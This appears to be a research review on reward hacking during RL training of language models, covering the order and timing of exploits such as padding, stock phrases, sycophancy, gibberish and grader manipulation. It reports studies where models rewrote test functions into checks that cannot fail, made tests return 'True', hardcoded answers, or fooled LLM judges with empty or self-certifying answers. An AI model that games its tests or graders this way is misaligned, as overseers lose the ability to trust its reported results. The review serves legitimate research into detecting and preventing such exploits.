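In a common description of overoptimization, answers first get longer, then pick up heavy formatting and stock phrases, then contain flattery or confidently stated errors, and finally turn into repetition and nonsense. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes a related escalation from surface features such as length and flattery, to fabricated reasoning and manipulation of the grader, and finally to tampering with the tests.

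Almost no study has tracked several of these exploits in one sweep. Evidence for their order comes mostly from separate experiments with different models, rewards and algorithms. These experiments usually report the training step at which an exploit appears rather than the KL, which makes them hard to compare. Deng and colleagues found that even with the same starting policy, exploits can appear at very different times if the training prompts, their order or settings such as the learning rate change.

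Fairly good evidence suggests that length exploits often appear early and that complete nonsense appears late, if at all. The order of the other exploits varies with the task and the reward. Models have attempted test tampering, supposedly the last stage, from the first training step.

### Longer answers

Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that responses grew steadily longer over RLHF training. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, Singhal's team also showed that length accounted for much of the apparent improvement from standard training. These findings established length as a common exploit but didn't show that it appeared before others.

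The best evidence on that point is a regression in the DPO study by Rafailov and colleagues. For each model size and checkpoint, they sampled responses to held-out prompts and fitted

ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] = c · (length of y) + error

Length explained a larger share of the variation in DPO's implicit reward (divided by β) at small KL budgets than at large ones, and a larger share in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesize that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features of the data, such as length.

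In the regression, length explains a larger share of the policy's change at small budgets than at large ones, but that doesn't mean answers were longest at small budgets. Suppose length contributes 2 units of variance to the log-ratio at every budget, and everything else contributes 1 unit at a small budget and 8 at a large one. Length's share then falls from 67% to 20%, although its effect hasn't changed. The regression therefore doesn't show at what budget padding passes a given frequency.

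Longer answers would tend to have larger log-ratios even if training had changed only the choice of words, because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens and is positive on average for the policy's own samples. This possible artefact should strengthen as KL grows, since for small changes the average log-ratio per token is proportional to the square of its spread. The regression showed the opposite trend, so the artefact probably isn't the explanation.

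A version of DPO that penalizes length gives some further support. At small KL, it had lower win rates than ordinary DPO but did better after correcting for length, as we would expect if length produces much of the early rise in win rate. All of this evidence comes from DPO on one summarization dataset, with no separate reward model, so the same order under PPO is only a reasonable guess.

Answers can also lengthen for reasons unrelated to the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide to reinforcement learning, reports that length bias appears at roughly steps 100 to 200, when the median answer keeps growing while the share of correct answers levels off. The guide's main remedy changes how training averages the loss over tokens and leaves the reward unchanged.

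Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Ring-Zero* when they trained a trillion-parameter model on mathematics with a programmatic reward. The untrained model wrote short answers, so in the first stage they summed the loss over all tokens to give long correct answers more influence on each update. The reasoning eventually became redundant and circular. They then fine-tuned the original model on shortened solutions and, from then on, divided each response's loss by its length. Researchers can test whether a reward model causes lengthening by scoring the same answers with and without padding.

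In some runs, answers get shorter. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a GRPO run meant to reduce sycophancy gained reward early, but then its answers shrank almost to the minimum length while KL rose. This suggests that the policy was collecting reward with truncated answers. After the researchers raised the minimum length, answer length stabilized and KL stayed close to zero.

### Stock phrases, formatting and flattery

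The most direct comparison of these exploits is the planted-bias experiment described earlier, by Wang and colleagues (a different team from the survey's), which used a prompted judge instead of a learned reward model. Each run had a bonus for one planted preference. They tried four preferences on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of health questions, with the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives the onset steps, with the range over the twelve thresholds in brackets:

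| Planted preference | General instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Polite or reassuring closings | none | 68 (68–79) |
| Certain words or stock phrases | 116 (115–161) | 91 (91–95) |
| A rigid three-part format | 301 (301–443) | none |
| Praise of its own answer | 478 (478–492) | 460 (460–466) |

On general instructions, stock words appeared long before formatting. A warm tone, the closest of the four exploits to flattery, appeared first on health questions but never took hold on general instructions. Self-praise came last on both datasets. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two missing exploits were too rare in those kinds of answer for the policy to find in the time available.

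The bonus was the same size in every run, so it doesn't explain the differences in timing. But each entry comes from a single run, and length was not one of the planted preferences. Each run also had only one planted bias. With several, a policy already earning a bonus for stock words might start exploiting formatting later, or not at all.

Stock phrases have also spread through deployed models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to favour answers containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, an increase that did not look alarming at the time, and rose further with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or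 about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions increased during training by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also found that the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 contained many examples with the words, so some of the growth may have come from training later models on earlier models' output. The habit therefore can't be placed on a KL axis, because a KL sweep keeps the reference policy and the data fixed.

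Flattery is part of sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines more narrowly as endorsing a false belief that the user has revealed in the prompt. The paper treats sycophancy as a function of optimization pressure, meaning a weaker KL penalty or a larger n in best-of-n. The covariance formula for gold reward applies here too. If s(y) is 1 for a sycophantic response and 0 for any other, the share of sycophantic responses under the exact solution changes at the rate

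d(share sycophantic)/dλ = Cov(s, r)

where λ is again 1/β. If the reward model favours agreement among the reference policy's own responses, sycophancy starts to rise with the first fraction of a nat. Nothing in the formula delays it until after answers have become longer or more heavily formatted.

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model provides little evidence about the order in which exploits appear. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

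If that explanation is right, the behaviour increased because OpenAI changed the mix of rewards, not because it optimized the policy further against the same reward. OpenAI published no KL figures or training steps for the update. Its standard offline tests had looked good and a small user trial had gone well, so an exploit of this kind can be common before anyone measures it.

### Confident error

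The evidence for placing confident error at a particular stage is weak, because the examples with reported timing don't involve reward models trained on preferences. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports two mathematics runs in which the reward came from the policy's own output. One rewarded agreement with the majority of 16 sampled solutions, and the other rewarded the policy's confidence in its answer. Accuracy collapsed after about 150 steps in both runs, with the first policy giving the same wrong answer every time and the second giving wrong answers confidently.

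In a coding experiment that used an incomplete test suite as a programmatic reward, Beigi and colleagues found that the model was often confidently wrong about programs that exploited the tests early in training, but much less often later. The share of its reasoning that presented such a program as a correct solution fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% by step 200, while the share that admitted the program was wrong rose from 11% to 74%. Expressions of uncertainty peaked in between.

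The team also dated three abilities that developed before cheating became frequent at about step 164. By a threshold of 0.25, the model could assess whether its own program was correct from about step 27, recognize what the incomplete tests would accept from about step 47, and reason about how to exploit the difference from about step 103. This order covers abilities within one exploit, so it can't show where confident error belongs among different exploits.

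### Repetition and nonsense

Repetition and nonsense are separate exploits, though they usually appear together at the end of the list. Both can appear in small amounts while an answer is still readable. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write stories, with rubric scores as the reward. A standard version of rubric training raised a measure of repeated word sequences from 11.51 to 13.58, while the paper's own method lowered it to 7.52. Models trained directly on their own verification scores also inserted stray symbols and non-English tokens into stories that otherwise made sense.

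Severe repetition seems to depend heavily on the KL penalty. *What Broke & Why* describes runs in which reward holds steady or climbs, KL rises, and the text degrades into loops or nonsense. The guide attributes this to a weak penalty combined with a reward for surface features such as length, keywords or format, and recommends a β of at least 0.005.

Text can also survive a great deal of optimization without becoming complete nonsense, as Stiennon and colleagues' summaries at 250 nats showed.

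Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to find gibberish that leading reward models score far above answers written by GPT-5. Random tokens scored poorly, so these models don't overrate nonsense in general. The researchers used no KL penalty and deliberately searched outside natural language. Their result shows that high-scoring gibberish exists, but it gives no reason to think an ordinary run would find it.

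Producing complete gibberish requires a very large KL from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token piece of gibberish a probability of one in 100,000. A policy that always writes that text has a KL of about 1,150 nats. With β = 0.05, the gibberish would need to score about 58 more than ordinary answers to offset the KL penalty. Repetition should be possible at far smaller KL budgets, because once a phrase has repeated a few times, a language model usually gives another repetition a high probability.

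### Exploiting the grader and the tests

In the survey's scheme, exploitation escalates as models become more capable, and tampering with tests is the final level. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found that models with only 3 and 4 billion parameters tried to tamper with tests at the very start of training. They trained the models with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. A programmatic reward gave 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing every test. The models were allowed to rewrite the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never suggested it.

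Training went through three phases:

- **Steps 0 to 10.** Many responses rewrote the tests, but the new tests still contained real checks, which the models' own solutions failed.
- **Steps 10 to 25.** Rewriting became less common and the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- **After about step 25.** Rewriting returned, now with the checks replaced by print statements that could not fail.

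The pattern appeared in all five seeds for both models. After 200 steps, the 4-billion-parameter model tampered with the tests on 99.9% of new problems when it had access to them, and the 3-billion-parameter model did so on 78.9%. Attempts were common from the first step, but successful tampering became dominant only after step 25, so the onset depends on which of the two a researcher counts. A chart of reward alone would show almost none of the early attempts.

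Wu and Tang think the models returned to tampering because honest solutions earned too little reward. The 4-billion-parameter model kept solving easy and medium problems honestly and never reached the third phase on them, but the smaller model did. Wu and Tang also capped how many correct solutions could count towards each update, with caps from 50 down to 10 out of 256 responses. Successful tampering began sooner in both models with lower caps.

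Rahman and colleagues' main experiments used learned graders, trained on synthetic checks of mathematical solutions rather than on people's preferences. In one set of runs, the policy learned to attempt the assigned problem and then add and solve an unrelated one. The grader judged the added solution and gave full marks, while accuracy on standard test problems fell almost to zero.

The timing depended on the type of grader. Rahman and colleagues trained the same policy against each type, and both types started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. With the two process graders, which assess each step of a solution before giving a verdict, training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps. With an outcome grader, which gives only a verdict, training went smoothly until it suddenly collapsed around step 400. Changing the grader's output format was thus enough to move the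 exploit by at least 300 training steps. Requiring a single answer with nothing after it prevented the exploit.

Other reward formulas in the same study led to opposite exploits. When 40% of the reward was the fraction of steps marked correct, the policy split simple operations into many small steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 at training step 270. When the formula divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into a single step. Under this second formula, answers did not get longer first, at least if length means the number of steps.

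### Gradual and abrupt onset

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt made an early claim that exploits appear suddenly. In 2022 they reported phase transitions in several reinforcement learning environments. As agents became more capable, their behaviour changed qualitatively at certain thresholds and true reward dropped sharply. The agents were not language models, and the study varied capability rather than KL, so the result is only an analogy for a sweep of the KL budget.

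Language models show both patterns. The collapse under Rahman and colleagues' outcome grader was abrupt, while the goblin habit grew over several model generations. In the planted-bias experiment, exploitation rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset in every run except the one with the three-part format. There, exploitation took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

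Wang and colleagues think the format spread slowly because it was hard for the model to produce. When they asked the untrained model for each planted behaviour, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Their explanation is plausible, but other causes are hard to rule out with only one gradual run.

Whether an onset looks abrupt also depends on the horizontal axis. Take a policy with two possible responses, one of which is an exploit that starts at a frequency of 0.1% and has the higher reward. Under the simple gradient ascent described earlier, the exploit spreads as follows:

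| Frequency of the exploit | Share of the training time needed to reach 50% | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 89% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 99% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 100% | 2.76 |

Plotted against training steps, the exploit rate barely changes for 99% of the run, then jumps from a tenth of responses to half. Plotted against KL, the same jump spans 2.4 of the 2.8 nats and looks gradual. While the exploit is rare, it gets little reinforcement and adds little to the KL.

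In a real network, responses share weights and many other behaviours change at the same time, so the contrast may be weaker. Still, most of the onset times here come from charts against training steps, and some onsets that look sudden could be smooth when plotted against KL.

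## What decides which exploit comes first?

Under the exact solution of the penalized objective, the order depends on how common each exploit is in the reference policy and how much reward it earns. Take two behaviours, A and B, with reference probabilities p_A and p_B and rewards r_A and r_B. Dividing one optimal probability by the other cancels the normalizing constant:

π(B)/π(A) = (p_B/p_A) · exp((r_B − r_A)/β)

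If A is more common at first but B earns more, B overtakes A when

1/β = ln(p_A/p_B) / (r_B − r_A)

The value of 1/β at which a behaviour appears rises only with the logarithm of its initial rarity. With a reward difference of 1, a behaviour that starts ten times rarer appears when 1/β is 2.3 higher, and one that starts a million times rarer appears when 1/β is 13.8 higher.

### Common exploits and rare triggers

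Suppose 91% of the reference policy's answers are ordinary and earn a reward of 0, 9% are padded and earn 1, and one in a million contains a trigger phrase and earns 4.

| 1/β | KL (nats) | Ordinary | Padded | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91% | 9% | 0.0001% |
| 2.31 | 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 3.43 | 3.3 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 3.80 | 6.3 | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 5.00 | 13.3 | 0.2% | 2.7% | 97% |

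Padding overtakes ordinary answers at 1/β ≈ 2.3, where the KL is 0.6 nats, and the trigger overtakes padding at 1/β ≈ 3.8, where the KL is 6.3 nats. The second crossover occurs at about ten times the KL of the first, but the two are quite close in β. A sweep that halved β from 0.5 to 0.25 would jump from 42% padding to 60% trigger phrases.

The first exploit to overtake ordinary answers is the one with the smallest ratio of log-rarity to extra reward, so common exploits don't always come first. If the trigger earned 6 instead of 4, it would overtake both other kinds of answer at 1/β ≈ 2.3, and padding would never be the most common behaviour.

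### Planted keywords

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested the effect of starting frequency in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded it for using a different word that the prompt never mentioned. The reward was programmatic, not a learned reward model. The last column, calculated from the starting frequency, gives the smallest KL at which half of all stories could contain the word.

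| Word | Starting frequency | Steps to 50% | Least KL for 50% (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.6 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 1.4 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 2.0 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 2.2 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 2.5 |

The order matches what the formula predicts for exploits with equal rewards. In an earlier run that rewarded several words at once, the words most closely associated with ancient forests also spread fastest.

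The spacing fits less well. If training moved through the exact solutions at a steady rate in 1/β, "Tuesday" would take 2.6 times as many steps as "forgotten". Under the simple gradient ascent described earlier, it would take about 39 times as many. The actual ratio was a little over 9. Above a frequency of about 1%, each halving added only a few steps, but going from 1.56% to 0.47% added 26. Prime Intellect describes the relationship as flattening below 1%, which is true of "ocean" and "copper" but not of "Tuesday". At a batch size of 128, a word with a frequency of 0.16% appears about once in five steps, so training has very little to reinforce at first.

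The frequencies of the rare words are also uncertain. All six figures are multiples of 1/640, so "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" may have appeared once, twice and three times in the baseline sample. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe. The experiment supports this for exploits as rare as roughly one response in 600, which is far more common than the one-in-a-million trigger.

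Rewarding "Tuesday" also changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than 5 percentage points, with "iron" up by 20, whereas rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else. Stories that mention Tuesday may already have differed from other stories in their vocabulary, in which case reweighting alone would change the frequency of the other words. A sudden change in apparently unrelated features can therefore be a sign of an exploit.

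### How hard the honest task is

In a second set of experiments, the prompts asked for prose that met several checkable requirements, such as using no commas. The reward was a weighted average of the honest score and a hidden reward for the word "silver". Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same and changed how the honest score was calculated:

| Honest score | Its course during training | Steps until half the answers contained "silver" |
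|---|---|---|
| 1 only if every check passes | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| The easiest check alone | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| 1 if any check passes | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the honest task was too hard for the model or already saturated, and more slowly when the model could still improve at it. The post gives one figure per condition, so a difference as small as 47 versus 51 could be chance.

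The overtaking formula doesn't predict this effect. If "silver" is equally likely in good and bad answers, the exponential factor splits into one part for the honest score and one for the word, so the word's frequency at a given β doesn't depend on the honest task. Prime Intellect attributes the effect to the training process, in which each update reinforces answers that score above average. When all answers get the same honest score, only the hidden word can raise an answer's score above the average.

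One attempt to block the exploit made it spread faster. The team added a rule against words containing the letter "v", such as "silver". Many ordinary words also contain a "v", so the honest score stopped improving early and the model turned to the hidden reward.

### Frequency times acceptance

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) let 14 exploits compete while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. The reward came from language models that compared each answer with a reference solution, not from reward models trained on preferences. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that is only a single brace, the words "Thought process:" or a claim to be correct.

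The untrained policy almost never wrote anything of the kind: 19 times in 174,760 responses. The team therefore planted the patterns in fine-tuning data at several frequencies. Before each run they calculated each pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded uses to expect per training step:

exposure = 256 responses × frequency of the pattern × share of problems on which the judge accepts it

An exploit's share is the percentage of answers that used it, were wrong, and were accepted by the judge. Its onset is the first of two consecutive evaluations at which this share was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level. At least one exploit reached this threshold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first to do so always had the highest exposure. Ranking exploits by acceptance rate alone gave the correct first exploit in six of these runs, and ranking by frequency alone did so in two.

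Six further runs had just two planted patterns each, chosen so that the pattern with higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two factors, frequency or acceptance rate. The pattern with higher exposure came first in all six. In one run, a pattern with a frequency of 2.1% and an acceptance rate of 61% came before one with 0.6% and 90%.

The onset step was roughly proportional to 1/exposure, so a pattern twice as common appeared in about half as many steps. This dependence on frequency is much stronger than the logarithmic one in the overtaking formula, which makes sense because the policy can learn only from exploits it samples.

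The formula is better at describing what happened afterwards. In four of the two-pattern runs, the judge accepted the first exploit less often than the other. In three of these, the higher-reward exploit had replaced the first by step 300. In the fourth, the higher-reward exploit had already disappeared from the policy's output. The exact solution never removes a response completely, but training can make one so rare that the policy stops sampling it.

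All the exploits in the main runs appeared on hard problems. Few honest answers earn a reward there, so GRPO gives each accepted exploit about 2.6 times as much credit as on easy problems. This pattern agrees with Prime Intellect's result for tasks that are out of reach, but not with its result for saturated tasks. The difference probably comes from how exploits were rewarded. "Silver" earned a bonus on top of the honest score, so even a model with a perfect honest score could gain from it. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, an exploit replaced a correct answer and earned the same reward, so the model had little to gain from exploits where correct answers were common.

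### Exploits that accompany good answers

An exploit can also get a head start by occurring in answers that deserve a high score anyway. If the reward is a quality score plus a bonus for the exploit, and s is 1 for answers containing the exploit and 0 for the rest, then

Cov(s, reward) = Cov(s, quality) + bonus · Var(s)

Under the exact solution, the exploit's share grows with 1/β at this rate, as in the earlier formula for sycophancy. The share therefore grows faster when the exploit is positively associated with quality and more slowly when the association is negative.

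Wang and colleagues ran planted-bias experiments with a prompted judge instead of a learned reward model, and their results fit this account. Over the first 60 steps, before any exploit had taken hold, they divided the odds of each behaviour in answers that did the task well by its odds in the other answers. On health questions the ratio was 1.02 for reassuring closings, 0.91 for stock words and 0.57 for self-praise, and the exploits appeared in that order. On general instructions it was 1.09 for stock words, 0.86 for the three-part format and 0.53 for self-praise, and the exploits again appeared in that order. Larger bonuses made the exploits appear earlier but did not change their order. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were six runs and the ratios were not adjusted for how common each behaviour was.

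Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can determine which exploit is common enough to become dominant. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, with a programmatic reward for passing the test. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on another model's solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, it cheated 96% of the time, almost always by making the test return "True". A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that skipped this fine-tuning cheated 61% of the time, always by changing the puzzle's target number. Because the models also differ in size, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning examples. In a better-controlled experiment, Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 fine-tuning examples each time and varied the share that cheated between 5%, 10% and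 20%. All three models tested were slowest to start cheating at 5%.

### Exploits with equal rewards

The exact solution keeps the original proportions among responses with the same reward. If a reference policy writes nine correct answers for every wrong answer that the checker accepts, the optimal policy does too. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives a reason to expect the same from ordinary training. It argues that, under certain regularity conditions, policy gradient methods converge to whichever of the highest-scoring policies is closest in KL to the starting policy. If the network can represent any distribution, that policy keeps the original odds among the highest-scoring responses.

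Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found that training departs from this prediction because prompts share parameters. Their task is small enough to calculate every probability exactly. Each of the 64 prompts asks for the product of two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible responses are the 100 two-digit strings. For each prompt, a programmatic checker accepts the right product and one wrong string. They varied how many prompts accepted the same wrong string, from one to all 64, while keeping the checker's number of errors constant.

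The policy was a two-layer transformer with about 100,000 parameters. Its hack fraction is the share of its probability on accepted answers that goes to wrong ones, averaged over prompts. This was 0.128 before reinforcement learning. After 400 steps with no KL penalty, the average over ten seeds fell to 0.025 when each wrong string worked on one prompt, and rose to 0.160 when the same string worked on every prompt.

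The fall to 0.025 was consistent across seeds, but the rise to 0.160 was not. The ten final values ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median of 0.11, which is below the starting level. A higher learning rate made the rise unmistakable. The table gives the average change in hack fraction with the Adam optimizer:

| Learning rate | Wrong string accepted on one prompt | Wrong string accepted on all 64 |
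|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

The widely accepted error did better than the narrowly accepted one at every learning rate in the table, but whether either rose above its starting level depended on the rate.

An equation that Li and colleagues take from earlier work shows how one prompt affects another. For very small gradient steps, the log-probability of response y to prompt x changes at the rate

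d ln π(y|x)/dt = (1/N) · sum over prompts x′ of Cov[r(x′, y′), K(x, y; x′, y′)]

N is the number of prompts, and the covariance is over the policy's responses y′ to prompt x′. K, the overlap between two gradients, is large when changing the weights to make y′ more likely on x′ also makes y more likely on x. If each prompt had its own parameters, K would be zero between different prompts, and only a prompt's own rewards would affect the policy's responses to it.

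For a wrong string h that produces similar gradients on every prompt, each prompt's contribution is roughly proportional to

π(h|x′) · (r(x′, h) − V)

where V is the pass rate, the share of the policy's answers that the checker accepts. Prompts that accept h push it up by 1 − V, and prompts that reject it push it down by V. Suppose the pass rate is 60% and the policy writes h equally often on all 64 prompts. If 48 prompts accept it, the total is 48 × 0.4 − 16 × 0.6 = +9.6, and h spreads. If only 16 accept it, the total is −22.4, and h declines even on the prompts where it earns full reward. Because the pass rate rises during training, an error can spread at first and be driven out later.

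This calculation covers only the effect of a string on itself. It matched the direction of the full cross-prompt effect in 93% of the cases Li and colleagues checked when averaged over prompts, but only 70% of the time for individual prompts. The evidence that sharing a network across prompts is the cause is stronger, because when the team gave each prompt its own copy, the hack fraction almost stopped depending on how many prompts accepted the error.

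A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards its original odds, which can make results worse. When each error worked on one prompt, raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 kept hacking from declining and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

A rare exploit that works everywhere may therefore overtake a common one that works only in some cases. Deng and colleagues, who found that the initial exploit rate alone doesn't determine onset, saw a similar pattern in coding tasks with a programmatic reward. Among programs that passed only the visible example tests, ordinary incorrect solutions were common at first and hardcoded answers were much rarer, yet hardcoding eventually dominated. A plausible reason is that an incorrect algorithm passes one problem's examples by luck, while hardcoding works on any problem whose examples are visible.

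### Differences between model families

How far an exploit spreads also depends on how readily a model carries it from one problem to another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* compared Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed programmatic checker. The researchers fine-tuned both models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, both models succeeded about 35% of the time, which suggests they were about equally able to find new ones. When the prompt didn't ask, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 in fewer than 5%.

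This comparison used fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. In separate reinforcement learning runs, mainly with 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models, EleutherAI found that exploits spread very slowly unless the prompt asked for them, and suspects that the weak transfer between problems is the reason. Yudelson and Ivanov report that the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model and Kimi K2.5 reliably learned to exploit coding environments through reinforcement learning, and that this behavior carried over to environments with a different structure.

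Exploits came to dominate in Deng and colleagues' runs, which used Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, so Qwen 3 models do not resist exploits in general. The problems in those runs all shared one loophole, whereas each of EleutherAI's 26 exploits worked on only some of the problems. By Li and colleagues' account, working on only some problems would be enough to slow an exploit down.

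Low starting frequency may have contributed too. According to the model card for *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, an unmodified Qwen 3 8B model exploited a later version of the problem set in only 0.9% of attempts, even when the prompt asked it to and described the flawed checker. The unprompted rate is presumably lower, and ordinary sampling measures such rates poorly. EleutherAI has since tried to estimate them by prompting a model with reasoning that makes exploits more likely and correcting for the prompting, but early in training the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. A hundredfold underestimate would shift the predicted overtaking point by only 4.6 in 1/β for a reward difference of 1, but it would make the predicted onset a hundred times too late if onset time is inversely proportional to exposure, as in Lyu and colleagues' runs.

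## How much do repeated runs differ in when an exploit appears and which one it is?

Two training runs with the same model, prompts and settings can start exploiting the reward at quite different steps, and sometimes they end with different exploits. Part of the variation comes from the reward model, whose errors change when developers retrain it with another seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). Part comes from the policy run, whose seed determines which responses it samples. The rest comes from training settings such as the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt.

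Many studies change several sources of randomness at once. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains models with GRPO to find items on a computer screen, the seed determines the 8,000 training prompts, their order and the sampled responses. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a single seed sets the initial policy, the initial reward model, the randomness of the environment and the preference labels. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) warns that common reinforcement learning software can give different results even with the same seed.

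### Retraining the reward model

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the seed, then fine-tuned each model with five further seeds. For two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and writing helpful dialogue replies, they trained the reward models on human comparisons. For the third, summarizing news factually, the reward came instead from a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another.

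On held-out data the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At 3 billion parameters they ranked 71.4% of Reddit summary pairs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But they disagreed about which of many summaries was best:

| Number of summaries (n) | Same choice, same pretraining seed | Same choice, different pretraining seeds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
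| 4 | 74% | 62% | 25% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Each model also overrated its own choices. By its own scores, its pick from 64 summaries was 2.21 points better than a random summary. The gain was 1.96 by the scores of other models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68, or 76% of 2.21, by the scores of models with other pretraining seeds. That share was 76% at every n from 2 to 64. Regressional Goodhart predicts a constant share when errors are independent noise, so the errors that vary with the seed seem to act like noise up to about 3 nats. This comparison can't detect errors that all the models share.

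PPO increased the reward models' disagreement about how to rank the policy's responses as training went on, especially when β was small and the pretraining seeds differed.

If errors differ between seeds, averaging several reward models should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five at a time and used a larger reward model, trained on the same data, as the gold measure. With the 3-billion-parameter models, the best of 64 summaries beat the reference policy's summary 85.3% of the time for a single reward model. The rate was 87.3% for an average over fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for an average over pretraining seeds. The benefit was larger under PPO with the smallest reward models, but gold reward still fell at low β:

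| β | Gold reward, single reward model | Gold reward, average over five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −0.82 |

Averaging isn't enough because each model's error has two parts, c + s, where c is common to all the models and s depends on the seed. Averaging five models divides the variance of s by five if the seed errors are independent, but it leaves c unchanged. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement doesn't remove c either, because c is the same in every model.

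The team found five exploits that the averaged reward didn't prevent. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, whichever reward model the policy trained against. Dialogue replies became lists more often. Lists made up about 8% of replies in the preference data, but roughly half of the policy's replies when it trained against the averaged reward or any of three of its five members. Lists were less common with the other two members, which could reflect differences between the reward models or chance in the policy runs.

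### Repeating the policy run

Wolf and colleagues trained against learned reward models, and only some seeds overoptimized beyond recovery. Deng and colleagues, who used a programmatic reward, have the largest collection of repeated runs, with 325 runs under 33 recipes and over 19 million rollouts.

They trained a smaller and a larger Qwen 3 model on programming problems. Code earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or a weaker check. In 305 runs, the prompt mentioned a test function without showing it, and the weaker check ran whatever version of that function the model wrote. In the other 20 runs, the weaker check used only the examples in the prompt, so a model could pass by hardcoding their answers.

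For the 305 runs, an attempt to weaken the tests counts as an exploit even if it fails or the submitted program is correct. A run can therefore pass the 50% onset threshold earlier than it would if only successful cheating counted.

The main comparison covers eight recipes for the larger model, with ten seeds each. Deng and colleagues repeatedly split each set of ten runs in half and used the median onset of one half to predict that of the other. They also predicted it with a simulator, SimHack, that had seen none of these runs. The table gives the average errors:

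| Recipe | Error of five real runs | Error of the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompt order 1 | 17% | 13% |
| Random prompt order 2 | 28% | 14% |
| Prompts with most exploits first | 27% | 8% |
| Prompts with most exploits last | 45% | 18% |
| Easiest prompts first | 9% | 10% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 16 | 40% | 19% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt instead of 16 | 22% | 8% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
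| Average | 23.5% | 11.3% |

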